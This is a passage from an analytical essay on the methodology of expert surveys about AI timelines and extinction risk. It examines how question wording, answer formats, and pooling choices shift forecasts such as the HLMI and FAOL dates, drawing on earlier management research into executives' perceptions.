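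Sund tried to answer the objection about relevance by asking hotel directors about something that affects hotels. Switzerland's statistical office expected the share of the population over 65 to grow from 15.5% in 2006 to 23% by 2030. Sund told the directors that forecasters had predicted an increase in the number of elderly people, then asked how probable the increase was and how certain they were of their estimate. The right probability was close to 100%. The 254 directors who replied gave 47% on average, and about two in three said 50% or less. Directors whose guests were mostly elderly did only a little better.

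Sund concludes that executives are "very poor informants" about their surroundings, but Sund's own data give a reason to doubt this. Directors who gave lower probabilities tended to feel less certain of them (correlation 0.64). A director who believed that the increase would not happen should have given a low number and felt sure of it, and one with no idea should have written something near 50%. It looks as if many directors used the probability scale to express confidence, so that "20%" meant "I wouldn't know". Some may have given the size of the increase instead of its probability, since the number of people over 65 was due to rise by more than half. So the errors in the hotel study, too, may have come as much from directors misreading the question as from misperceiving their surroundings.

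*What Executives Notice* (Sutcliffe, 1994) found that top teams' accuracy in judging how unstable their surroundings were depended on how they scanned for information and how centralised the firm was. This suggests that their errors were at least partly systematic.

### Why a wrong map may be enough

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, argued that people act on what they believe about their surroundings and so help to create the surroundings they then face. He called this enactment, and rejected the assumption that managers perceive, well or badly, a fixed environment outside the firm. For example, a shopkeeper who is convinced that the high street is dying stops repainting the front and cuts the opening hours, which keeps customers away and adds to the street's decline. On this view, researchers who want to understand firms should measure perceptions, because managers act on them.

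Sutcliffe wrote, in a passage Sund quotes, that accuracy may matter less than having "some map that brings order to the world and prompts action". Weick liked to tell a story that makes the same point, about soldiers lost in a snowstorm in the Alps. They found their way back with a map that they later discovered was of the Pyrenees. The map had calmed them down and got them moving.

Sutcliffe and Weber (2003), in *The high cost of accurate knowledge*, compared the accuracy of executives' perceptions of their markets with their companies' later financial results. Companies whose executives were moderately accurate did better than those whose executives were highly accurate or highly inaccurate. A straight-line correlation would miss this relationship, which may be one reason earlier studies of accuracy and performance gave mixed results. The finding also limits the lesson of the map story,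 because companies with highly inaccurate executives did worse.

Enactment is a good defence of perceptual measures when the aim is to explain behaviour. McIver and colleagues likewise recommend perceptual measures for studying managers' decisions and objective ones for studying external conditions. If a researcher leaves an AI company because they put the chance of extinction at 20%, that estimate explains the resignation, whether or not it is sensible. But enactment does not justify quoting the 5% as the size of a risk.

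Enactment also makes AI forecasts harder to check, because the respondents build the technology they are forecasting. If their worry leads them and others to take precautions that prevent the disaster, a forecast that was reasonable when they made it will look too gloomy afterwards.

### When managers gave numbers about their own firm

Economists have since found a better way to ask. In a monthly survey that began in 2014 and grew to about 1,750 American firms, Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2022), in *Surveying business uncertainty*, asked executives how their own firm would do over the next year. Each executive named five possible outcomes, for instance for the growth of sales, and gave each a probability. An answer might look like this:

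| Outcome | Sales growth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −10% | 10% |
| Low | 0% | 20% |
| Middle | 4% | 40% |
| High | 8% | 20% |
| Highest | 15% | 10% |

Expected growth is the average of the five outcomes weighted by their probabilities, here 3.7%. The standard deviation, about 6.2 percentage points, is the measure of uncertainty. The executive doesn't have to decide what "uncertain" or "dynamic" means or make comparisons with other industries.

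A year later, the researchers can see each firm's actual sales. A single firm is weak evidence, because an executive who reported a wide spread may still be nearly right by chance. Across many firms, though, those that reported wider spreads should have larger forecast errors, and they did. Firms that expected higher growth also tended to grow faster.

In 2015, the US Census Bureau asked 35,000 manufacturing plants questions of this type. Bloom, Davis and colleagues found, in *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty*, that the plants' expectations and stated uncertainty both varied strongly with the average and the spread of their past results. Tosi, Aldag and Storey had made essentially the same comparison between perceived uncertainty and past volatility with 22 firms. In the Census data, the relationship was clearly positive.

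Tallon and Kraemer surveyed executives in 196 firms about the benefits of information technology and also judged their perceptions to be "more fact than fiction". Their test is weaker, because they used the firm's performance as the final check on accuracy, and executives of a thriving firm may give information technology some of the credit whether or not it helped.

The business surveys make it hard to believe that managers generally can't tell how volatile their business is. They fit much better with the view that the old scales were noisy and measured something different from the index. They don't refute Mezias and Starbuck, though, because the surveys used a different kind of question. Executives plan around next year's sales, see the monthly figures and find out every year how wrong they were. People seem to perceive such things well when asked for numbers. ESPAI's main questions already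 require numerical answers, which is an advantage over Duncan's scale, but nobody has had yearly practice in forecasting HLMI, let alone extinction.

### Tests that carry over

Most of the methods management researchers used to test their questionnaires work just as well for AI experts. The simplest is to change only a question's wording. Starbuck and Mezias suspected that questions about interpretations drew more erratic answers than questions about facts, and experiments like those built into ESPAI can settle such suspicions.

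Researchers can also compare instruments, as Downey, Hellriegel and Slocum did with the two early questionnaires on uncertainty. They can do this without knowing the future, as long as they have two questions that should have the same or nearly the same answer. ESPAI's questions on HLMI and FAOL are such a pair. Milliken's distinctions help identify which questions are equivalent. The question of when machines will be able to do every task concerns a state of the world, whereas the question about long-run impact concerns an effect, and someone can be quite sure of the state but have little idea of the effect.

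Survey results also depend on who is in the field to answer. Starbuck once edited a manuscript that listed coal mining and garbage collection among the occupations with high job satisfaction. The respondents had stayed in those jobs, and those who hated the work and could leave had presumably left. Authors at AI conferences also chose their field and stayed. People who think the field is heading for catastrophe may have quit, or may have joined it to prevent one, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

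The last method, checking answers against an objective measure, is the one management researchers relied on most. Researchers can do this person by person for questions about a respondent's own work, as in trials that time programmers with and without AI. They can't do it for almost everything else that AI surveys ask.

### One world

Tosi, Aldag and Storey could correlate managers' ratings with volatility because volatility varied across their 22 firms. ESPAI's 2,778 respondents all judge the same future, so their answers to any single question can't be correlated with the outcome, which is the same for all of them.

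When thirty employees rate the cold in their office at the same moment, their ratings cannot show whether ratings follow the temperature, because there is only one temperature. If one employee writes 2 and another 9, the difference comes from the people, from where they sit or from chance. Even if all thirty write 8, that doesn't prove much, since they may all have just come back from the same overheated canteen.

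In the same way, when one researcher puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 50%, the state of the world can't explain the gap. They may have different information, dispositions or versions of the question, or one may have answered in a hurry. The spread of answers in a single survey is evidence about the respondents and what they know. Whether wide or narrow, the spread alone doesn't show whether the group's answers track the actual risk.

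To see whether ratings follow the temperature, the office manager has to compare several rooms or several days. An AI survey allows a similar comparison across questions. ESPAI asked when AI would master each of 39 tasks, and each task has its own true date. If AI masters the tasks in the order experts expected, their answers contain information about AI, even if every predicted date is ten years too late.

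Comparing questions has a further advantage when the same person answers both. With the four parts of an answer from before, the difference between two answers is:

answer 1 − answer 2 = (W₁ − W₂) + (F₁ − F₂) + (N₁ − N₂)

The disposition D cancels out because it is part of both of the respondent's answers. Suppose a bold forecaster expects one task in 3 years and another in 9, and a cautious one expects them in 6 and 12. Their dates differ, but both expect the second task to take 6 years longer than the first. If the questions also have the same wording and format, most of the framing effect cancels out too.

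The ranking that remains after subtracting a respondent's general leaning may still be easy to get right. Anyone can guess that AI will fold laundry before it runs a hospital, so a good ranking is impressive only if it beats an outsider's. A leaning that affects all dates equally also may not affect all subjects equally. If a respondent is cautious about dates and gloomy about consequences, subtracting one answer from another removes the leaning when both are dates, but not when one is a date and the other is a judgment about danger.

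The days in the office correspond to repeated surveys. Altig and colleagues faced the one-world problem when they combined all their firms' answers into an index for the United States, which has only one economy, so they tested the index over time. They report in a 2019 version of their paper that the index helped predict a range of business-cycle indicators beyond what each indicator's own past could predict.

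A monthly survey produces dozens of readings within a few years, but ESPAI has had four rounds since 2016, and a correlation over four points is very weak evidence. A shared mood can also look like a response to evidence, but researchers can partly tell them apart by checking which answers change. If AI gets much better at writing software in a year when robots hardly improve, respondents who follow the evidence should predict earlier dates for programming tasks and roughly the same dates for folding laundry, whereas a shared mood would shift both.

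## Experiments that change only the wording of the question

ESPAI randomly assigns respondents different wordings of questions about the same future. Apart from chance differences, the groups therefore have the same average information, dispositions and noise. In the four-part model, the gap between two groups' average answers is then F₁ − F₂, the difference between the effects of the two wordings.

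An experiment that changes only the wording of a question shows how the answers differ between versions, but not which wording gives the better answer. The difference reveals a framing effect only if the two versions should have the same answer, or if logic settles which answer should be higher.

Some changes of wording have no detectable effect. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise research on AI safety. Half of those asked read four examples of such research, and the other half read the same four plus a fifth, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The 1,329 answers showed no difference between the two groups beyond chance. Answers about dates and about extinction depended much more on the wording.

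### Fixed dates and fixed probabilities

In 2023, the forecast for HLMI reached 50% at 17 years ahead among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, and at 34 years ahead among those who were given dates (10, 20 and 40 years away) and asked for probabilities. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, since the groups gave 875 and 837 answers and fixed dates also led to later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were fourteen months apart and separated by the launch of ChatGPT.

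One plausible explanation is that many respondents have no exact date in mind and work one out from whatever numbers the question supplies. A researcher might feel only that HLMI is some decades off. Asked how likely it is within 10, 20 and 40 years, they might write 15%, 35% and 60% because those seem sensible, which puts their 50% point at about 32 years. If the question instead asks how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, the same researcher, with the same view of AI, might find 5, 15 and 40 years just as sensible, which puts their 50% point at 15 years.

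Misreading may add to the gap. Grace and colleagues discarded 206 participants' answers to the milestone questions because the probabilities fell over time, although anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. They discarded another 117 answers that added up to 100%, from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere in the survey. These people had probably divided 100% among the dates. Someone who does this and writes 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years means that HLMI has an even chance of coming within 20 years, but the analysis treats the answer as an even chance within 40. Such answers stayed in the data if the person never gave falling probabilities, and they made the fixed-date forecast later.

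There is a little evidence on which format works better. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a 2024 poster by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, compared two similar formats among 1,147 people recruited online. Participants forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble, either by dividing 100% among fixed ranges of values or by giving a value for each of five fixed probabilities. They did this in several surveys, so the researchers could check whether the same people were accurate each time. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges.

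This only slightly favours the format that put HLMI 17 years away, because the poster is about reliability, and a format can consistently separate good forecasters from bad ones while making everybody's dates too early. The 17-year format also confused some people, who gave values that went down as the probabilities went up.

### Every task and every occupation

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is larger. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the reason. If the two definitions describe nearly the same event, most of the gap is a framing effect, but the questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation".

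Only the HLMI question came with the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question had to allow for wars and collapses, which should make their dates later. This difference could explain much of the gap only if they thought a lasting disruption was quite likely.

The order of the questions also differed. Before they gave a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science. Someone who has just estimated eighty years for mathematicians can't consistently estimate fifty for all occupations. Respondents to the HLMI question didn't do this exercise.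 It isn't obvious that the exercise biased the answers, because thinking about the hardest occupation to automate is a sensible way to estimate when all of them will be automated.

Other answers suggest that part of the problem lies with HLMI. The combined forecasts put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers, and the solution of a long-standing open problem in mathematics, later than HLMI, even though machines that can do every task can do all three. The mathematics problem was an ordinary task question outside the block on occupations, so the order within that block can't be the whole explanation. Some respondents may have taken "high-level machine intelligence" to mean a very capable AI system and forecast when that would arrive, without considering everything that "every task" includes.

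Grace and colleagues estimated the date a third way, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, and assuming progress would continue at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is weaker support for the HLMI date than it seems, because each respondent answered about only one area, and machines can do everything only when the slowest area reaches human level.

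Both wording changes seem to multiply the predicted time rather than add a fixed number of years. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance within 4 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 14, a factor of 3.5. For a 50% chance, the factor was 3.9. Asking about fixed dates instead of fixed probabilities doubled the predicted time to HLMI. Wording can therefore shift a forecast of "within ten years" by a decade or more, and a forecast for the next century by many decades.

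### Three questions about extinction

Each respondent who reached the end of the 2023 survey got one of three questions about the same extinction-level outcome. All three began "What probability do you put on". The cause was "future AI advances" in the first question and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the second. The third repeated the first and added "within the next 100 years". The table shows the answers alongside those to the earlier headline question, on the long-run impact of HLMI.

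| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" impact, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

(Grace and colleagues' text describes the shares for the three extinction questions as "greater than 10%", but their chart has "10% or higher", which must be right. If 51% of the answers about control had been above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.)

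Respondents gave slightly lower probabilities for extinction within 100 years than for extinction at any time, as they should, since the first can't be more likely than the second. The difference is small either because they expect most of the danger in this century or because they paid little attention to the time limit.

The answers about control are incoherent, because the narrower question drew higher answers than the broader one. Extinction caused by human failure to control advanced AI systems is only one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, which could also happen through deliberate misuse by a government, for example. Its probability therefore can't exceed the total. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 1.2 given the spread of the answers. In 2022, with far fewer answers, the medians were also 5% for the broader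 question and 10% for the narrower one, and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, offers an explanation. In this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description brings a certain amount of support to mind, in the form of arguments and examples, and

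judged probability = support for the outcome / (support for the outcome + support for the alternative)

Suppose that "AI advances cause extinction" brings one unit of support to mind, against 19 for the alternative. The respondent would then judge the probability to be 1/20, or 5%. If the mention of control reminds the respondent of more arguments and raises the support to two units, the judged probability becomes 2/21, or nearly 10%.

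Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already found a close parallel in 1983. People thought it was more likely that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people than that a flood anywhere in North America would drown that many. The second description includes the first, but only the first gives a cause for the flood.

Under support theory, the higher answer can be the more accurate one. In an experiment by Tversky and Koehler, students put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of above 90%. ESPAI's broad question may likewise have drawn answers that were too low because it gave respondents nothing specific to think about.

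Some respondents may also have read the wording about control differently, taking the inability to control AI as given and estimating how likely it would then be to cause extinction. That probability can be higher than 5% without contradiction. A version that begins "humans lose control of advanced AI systems, and this causes" would rule out this reading and show how much of the gap is due to support.

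Either way, the result weakens an argument in AI Impacts' FAQ. The FAQ argues that if some researchers put the risk over the next hundred years at 5% or more, and others put the risk from one particular route at 5% or more, then the group as a whole must think the total risk is at least 5%. By the same logic, a median of 10% for loss of control means the group must put the total at 10% or more, but the people who answered the question about the total gave a median of 5%.

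The mean probability of an "extremely bad" impact on the headline question was 9%, against 16.2% for the plainest extinction question. Nearly everyone who answered an extinction question had already answered the headline question. The headline figure should be at least as high, because an "extremely bad" impact should include extinction, and assuming that HLMI exists should, if anything, make an AI disaster more likely. The difference in format probably contributed to the gap. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes on the headline question, while the extinction questions had a single blank. People often start from an equal split among the options and adjust from there, which would mean starting at 20% for each of five outcomes but at 50% for an event that either happens or doesn't. This comparison was not randomized, so the position of the questions in the survey may also have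 contributed.

Some of the high answers may not be probabilities. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that people sometimes write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. If a tenth of the respondents did this, they would account for 5 of the 16 points in the mean. Removing their answers would hardly change the median. The new median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5% according to an AI Impacts calculation about people who drop out.

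### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

All of ESPAI's questions about extinction ask for a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a different answer format in a survey it ran alongside the XPT. The respondents were 912 college graduates rather than experts, and Williams describes them as largely from the UK and the US. When they answered in percentages, their median answers were close to those of the tournament participants.

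| Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | From any cause | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, as "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

For the last row, the institute went back to the same graduates and first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and for extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000. If ESPAI's 5% fell by as much, it would be less than 1 in 10 million.

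The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. People mostly meet the phrase "1 in X" in connection with rare events such as lottery wins, so the format alone might invite tiny numbers. The examples alone might do it too. The graduates were also answering for the second time, with no random group that simply answered the old question again. A proper test would need four random groups:

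| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | the usual question | not tried |
| "1 in X" | not tried | the follow-up survey |

ESPAI had enough respondents in 2023 to put about 660 in each group, as many as answered the question about control.

A later trial suggests that the examples strongly influenced people's answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that when the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They seem to have meant that extinction was less likely than anything they had been shown, or about as unlikely as the rarest item. Their answers rank extinction among the examples, so the number depends on where the list ends.

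If so, the ranking of risks may be more trustworthy than the probabilities. As a rough check, the graduates' median for AI was 2/5 of their median for all causes in the percentage format and 1/2 in the "1 in X" format. The ratio hardly changed, even though the estimates themselves changed by a factor of more than half a million.

Examples can also push answers up, and towards the truth. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000.

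The graduates' second set of answers isn't obviously better than the first. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million per century. An estimate of 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 from all causes, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI, is well below Ord's figure for asteroids and comets alone. The graduates may have had no view about numbers this small and picked one from the list.

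Researchers have known for decades that people's estimates of small probabilities are unstable. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people mostly treat a very unlikely event as having zero probability, but overrate it once somebody asks them to think about it, as a survey on extinction always does. Morris also describes plans to test whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer.

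### Do experts mean 5% when they write it?

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace argues that rounding doesn't explain answers of 5%. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt they ought to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and she sees no reason why they would write 5. This is a good answer to the idea that respondents merely round up, but the college graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction and later gave numbers hundreds of thousands of times smaller. So at least among the public, people who give a tiny probability in one answer can give 5% in another. They may treat the percentage scale as a rating scale on which 5 means "low". Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to give an optimistic estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction and said about 15%.

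Grace also argues that if 5% means almost nothing, it is unclear what the many people who wrote 10% or 50% meant. It would be odd if respondents' true beliefs included many values above 10%, hardly any near 5% and many near zero. This argument is stronger, since someone who writes 50% surely doesn't mean one in a million. The median could still overstate respondents' beliefs, though, because someone who writes 5% might mean 0.5%.

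Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI risk gave a median of 9% for an extinction-level outcome, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. If a few examples of rare events were enough to bring people down to tiny numbers, the first group's estimates should already be tiny, since they will have met such examples. This counts against the view that the 5% is a beginner's mistake that disappears with thought. But people also think about AI risk because it worries them, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison can't show how further thought would change everyone else's estimates.

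One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. Grace and colleagues likewise suggest that AI researchers' training may protect them. Both points are reasonable, but the public's answers fell by a factor of 600,000, so experts could be far less susceptible and still change their answers a hundredfold. ESPAI's respondents also gave dates twice as far away when the format changed, so their training doesn't protect them from wording effects in general.

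So far there is no direct evidence about experts. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not tried the examples on experts or superforecasters, and in October 2025 Grace knew of only one observation of the effect. Grace adds that even if the effect is common, someone would have to show that the lower answers are more reliable. Researchers can test this with questions whose answers are known, such as the chance that lightning kills a given person. Karger reported early results from a few hundred people, in which some ways of asking about rare events produced more accurate answers than others.

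### Does the question suggest the answer?

Some researchers object that the survey creates the worry it reports. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that questions about extinction promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, according to Scientific American. He said many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the survey asks about extinction without naming a mechanism.

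ESPAI's three extinction questions did not tell respondents to assume HLMI, and their medians were at least as high as the headline question's, so that assumption doesn't produce the 5%. The question about control names a mechanism, at least in outline, and it drew the highest answers. If AI Impacts took van Erven's advice and described more mechanisms, the numbers would probably rise, as support theory predicts.

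AI Impacts answers the broader charge by pointing to the order of the questions. Half of the respondents rated the scenarios about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers before the survey first mentioned extinction, as an example of an "extremely bad" impact. The questions devoted to extinction came at the end. Respondents therefore didn't spend the whole survey thinking about human extinction before giving the headline answer.

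However, the order of the questions can't remove a suggestion within a question. The headline question gives human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, and no respondent saw a version without that example. A random half could get a version whose example is a permanent dictatorship or a deep economic collapse. The order also doesn't show whether the earlier scenarios changed the headline answers. Anyone can check this in the anonymised answers that Grace and colleagues have published, because a computer chose who would see those scenarios.

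Even a strong effect of this kind would not make the survey pointless. Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and the only way to find out is to ask them. But Morris's observation about unlikely events applies here. The survey measures how likely researchers think extinction is while they are considering it, and they may think it less likely on an ordinary working day.

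### What holds under every wording

In every version of ESPAI's question, at least half of the researchers put the probability of an extremely bad or extinction-level outcome at 5% or more, and at least 38% put it at 10% or more. This makes it hard to argue that only a fringe of the field is concerned about such outcomes. Anyone who argues this would have to assume that more than a third of AI researchers write 10% or more for something they consider practically impossible.

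In both question formats, respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 35 years of 2023. When asked about occupations, they put the even chance after 2100. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the year in which researchers expect machines to take over all human work is using the HLMI answer and leaving out the occupations answer, which was 2116, 69 years later.

The 5% figure has not been tested as hard as its stability suggests. The median stayed at 5% or 10% when AI Impacts changed the cause, time limit and number of outcomes in the question, but respondents always answered in percentages and never saw examples of rare events. When the institute changed both conditions in a survey of the public, the answer fell by a factor of more than half a million.

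## How individual answers become a headline number

ESPAI's analysts calculated the 2047 date for HLMI from 1,714 people's answers and the 2116 date for FAOL from 774 people's answers. Even with perfectly worded questions, they would have had to choose how to combine the answers into one date, and other reasonable choices lead to quite different dates.

### From three points to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how the probability that the milestone has arrived rises over time. They use the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. Two numbers determine its shape, and the analysts choose the two that minimise

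(stated probability − curve's probability)², added up over the three points

They then average the heights of all the curves at each future year:

combined probability by year t = (P₁(t) + P₂(t) + … + Pₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The analysts need curves because half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities, and nobody can average "20 years" with "30%". The raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out question by question, require no curve. These are the medians:

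| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90% | 5, 20, 50 | 40, 70, 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

(The last date differs between the two milestones because of a slip in an earlier round, which the team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

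The date for HLMI is 24 years after the survey, well within the period the questions covered. The date for FAOL is 93 years after the survey, but half of the respondents answered no questions about dates more than 50 years away. For them, the rest of the curve comes from the gamma formula.

For a respondent who gives the median answers for FAOL, 0%, 2% and 10%, the best-fitting gamma curve reaches 50% after about 150 years. A lognormal curve, another common choice for waiting times, fits the three answers just as well but reaches 50% after more than 200 years, and the respondent gave no information that favours either curve. At least 15% of those who received fixed dates put the chance of FAOL at 0% even within 50 years. Their three zeros fit any curve that stays near zero for that long, whether it starts to rise in 2080 or in 3000.

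Every gamma curve also climbs to 100% eventually, so the method can't represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never be able to do every job. In 2023, when respondents wrote "never" for a date, the team entered 100,000,000 years. In 2022, it had entered the latest year anyone else had given. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 results do not depend on the exact figure. This is plausible, because a curve that stays at zero until the year 3000 and one that stays there for a million years both add zero to the average for 2116.

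### The same answers, analysed again

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts in December 2024, changing one choice at a time, starting with the gamma curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can fit two of a respondent's points exactly but usually misses the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

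The cause is the squared error, which gives a gap of 5 percentage points the same weight at 50% as at 99%, although near 99% it can separate real doubt from almost none. Adamczewski tried a measure that penalises errors near certainty more heavily, and then more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much.

This is surprising after the example of 150 and 200 years, and Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding it. Part of the explanation may be that the method averages probabilities, not dates. At 93 years, the gamma curve in the example gives a probability of about 27% and the lognormal curve about 23%. The curves reach 50% more than fifty years apart, but in any given year they contribute nearly the same amount to the average.

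Changing the pooling rule had a far larger effect. Adamczewski replaced the mean of the curves with their median, the height of the middle curve in each year. For every milestone examined, the median forecast began later than the mean forecast and finished earlier. In the early years, a few people who expect fast progress pull the mean up, and in later years a few who expect very slow progress hold it down. These few answers have little effect on the median, so it suggests less uncertainty.

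Averaging the years instead of the probabilities hardly gives a usable figure. Among the 875 people who gave years for HLMI, the mean time until a 90% chance of it was 457,000 years. Four answers of "never", each entered as 100,000,000 years, are enough to produce that mean.

Adamczewski also merged the answers on HLMI and FAOL and gave them equal weight, on the view that they are two wordings of one question. These are the dates by which each analysis reaches a given probability:

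| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The largest change is from 2843 to 2103. If a quarter of a group puts the chance of an event near zero for centuries, the mean cannot rise above 75% in that time, however sure everyone else is. The median can pass 75% once just over half of the group does. Adamczewski found that opinion on FAOL is split in this way, with many respondents' curves near 0% for 2080 and 2100, many near 100%, and fewer in between. An average of about 50% around 2116 therefore mostly reflects two camps of similar size, and few respondents would themselves put the chance near 50%.

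A median forecast describes a typical respondent, but it is a poor guide to how uncertain a reader should be because it leaves out the minority who expect a very long wait. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the years.

The practical case for merging the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that a single date would stop people from picking whichever they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey. Seven reported a date for at least one of the two milestones, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. Merging also has a precedent, since Grace and colleagues had already merged the answers to the fixed-date and fixed-probability questions, which also differ widely.

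The merged date of 2073 is a compromise between answers to two questions, and it depends on how they are weighted. If every answer counted equally, the HLMI question would carry 69% of the weight, and the merged date would be earlier. The gap between the two published dates is also evidence that the answers are unstable, which readers can't see from a merged date alone. It seems better to publish all three dates than only the merged one.

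### Combining 1%, 5% and 50%

ESPAI respondents state risk as a percentage, so analysts don't need to fit curves to their answers, but they still have to choose how to combine them. If three researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 18.7%.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three answers have odds of 1/99, 5/95 and 1. The cube root of their product is 0.081, which converts to a probability of 0.081/1.081, or about 7.5%.

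Changing one answer at a time shows what each method responds to:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| 1%, 5%, 90% | 5% | 32% | 14.4% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| 0%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18.3% | 0% |

The mean barely changes if the least worried researcher answers one in ten thousand instead of 1%. Pooled odds change much more, but a single answer of 0% makes them zero, whatever everyone else answered. Adamczewski therefore could not use them for the dates, where many respondents had answered 0% or 100%. An analyst can replace the zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. If one respondent in ten answered 0%, using one in a million instead of 1% would divide the pooled odds by about 2.5.

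The best method depends on why people disagree. If one of the three researchers has the right probability and we have no idea which, the chance of disaster is a third of 1% plus a third of 5% plus a third of 50%, which is the mean. Suppose instead that all three have the same evidence, which supports 5%, but dispositions and noise push their odds up or down by similar factors. If one researcher's odds are ten times too high and another's are ten times too low, the answers are 34.5%, 5% and 0.5%. The median and the pooled odds both recover 5%, but the mean is 13%, because multiplying the odds by ten adds far more percentage points than dividing them by ten takes away.

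In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, almost twice the median of 5%. Raising the answers that are already above the median raises the mean but leaves the median unchanged. If the 38% of respondents who answered 10% or more had all answered 99%, the median would still have been 5%, but the mean would have been above 37%. A smaller shift of this kind occurred between 2022 and 2023, when the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the median stayed at 5%.

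It would be wrong to call either figure the researchers' estimate of the risk.

### A forecast of other people's verdicts

Sometimes a report makes a simpler mistake and describes an answer as if it belonged to a different question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first LEAP report, did this.

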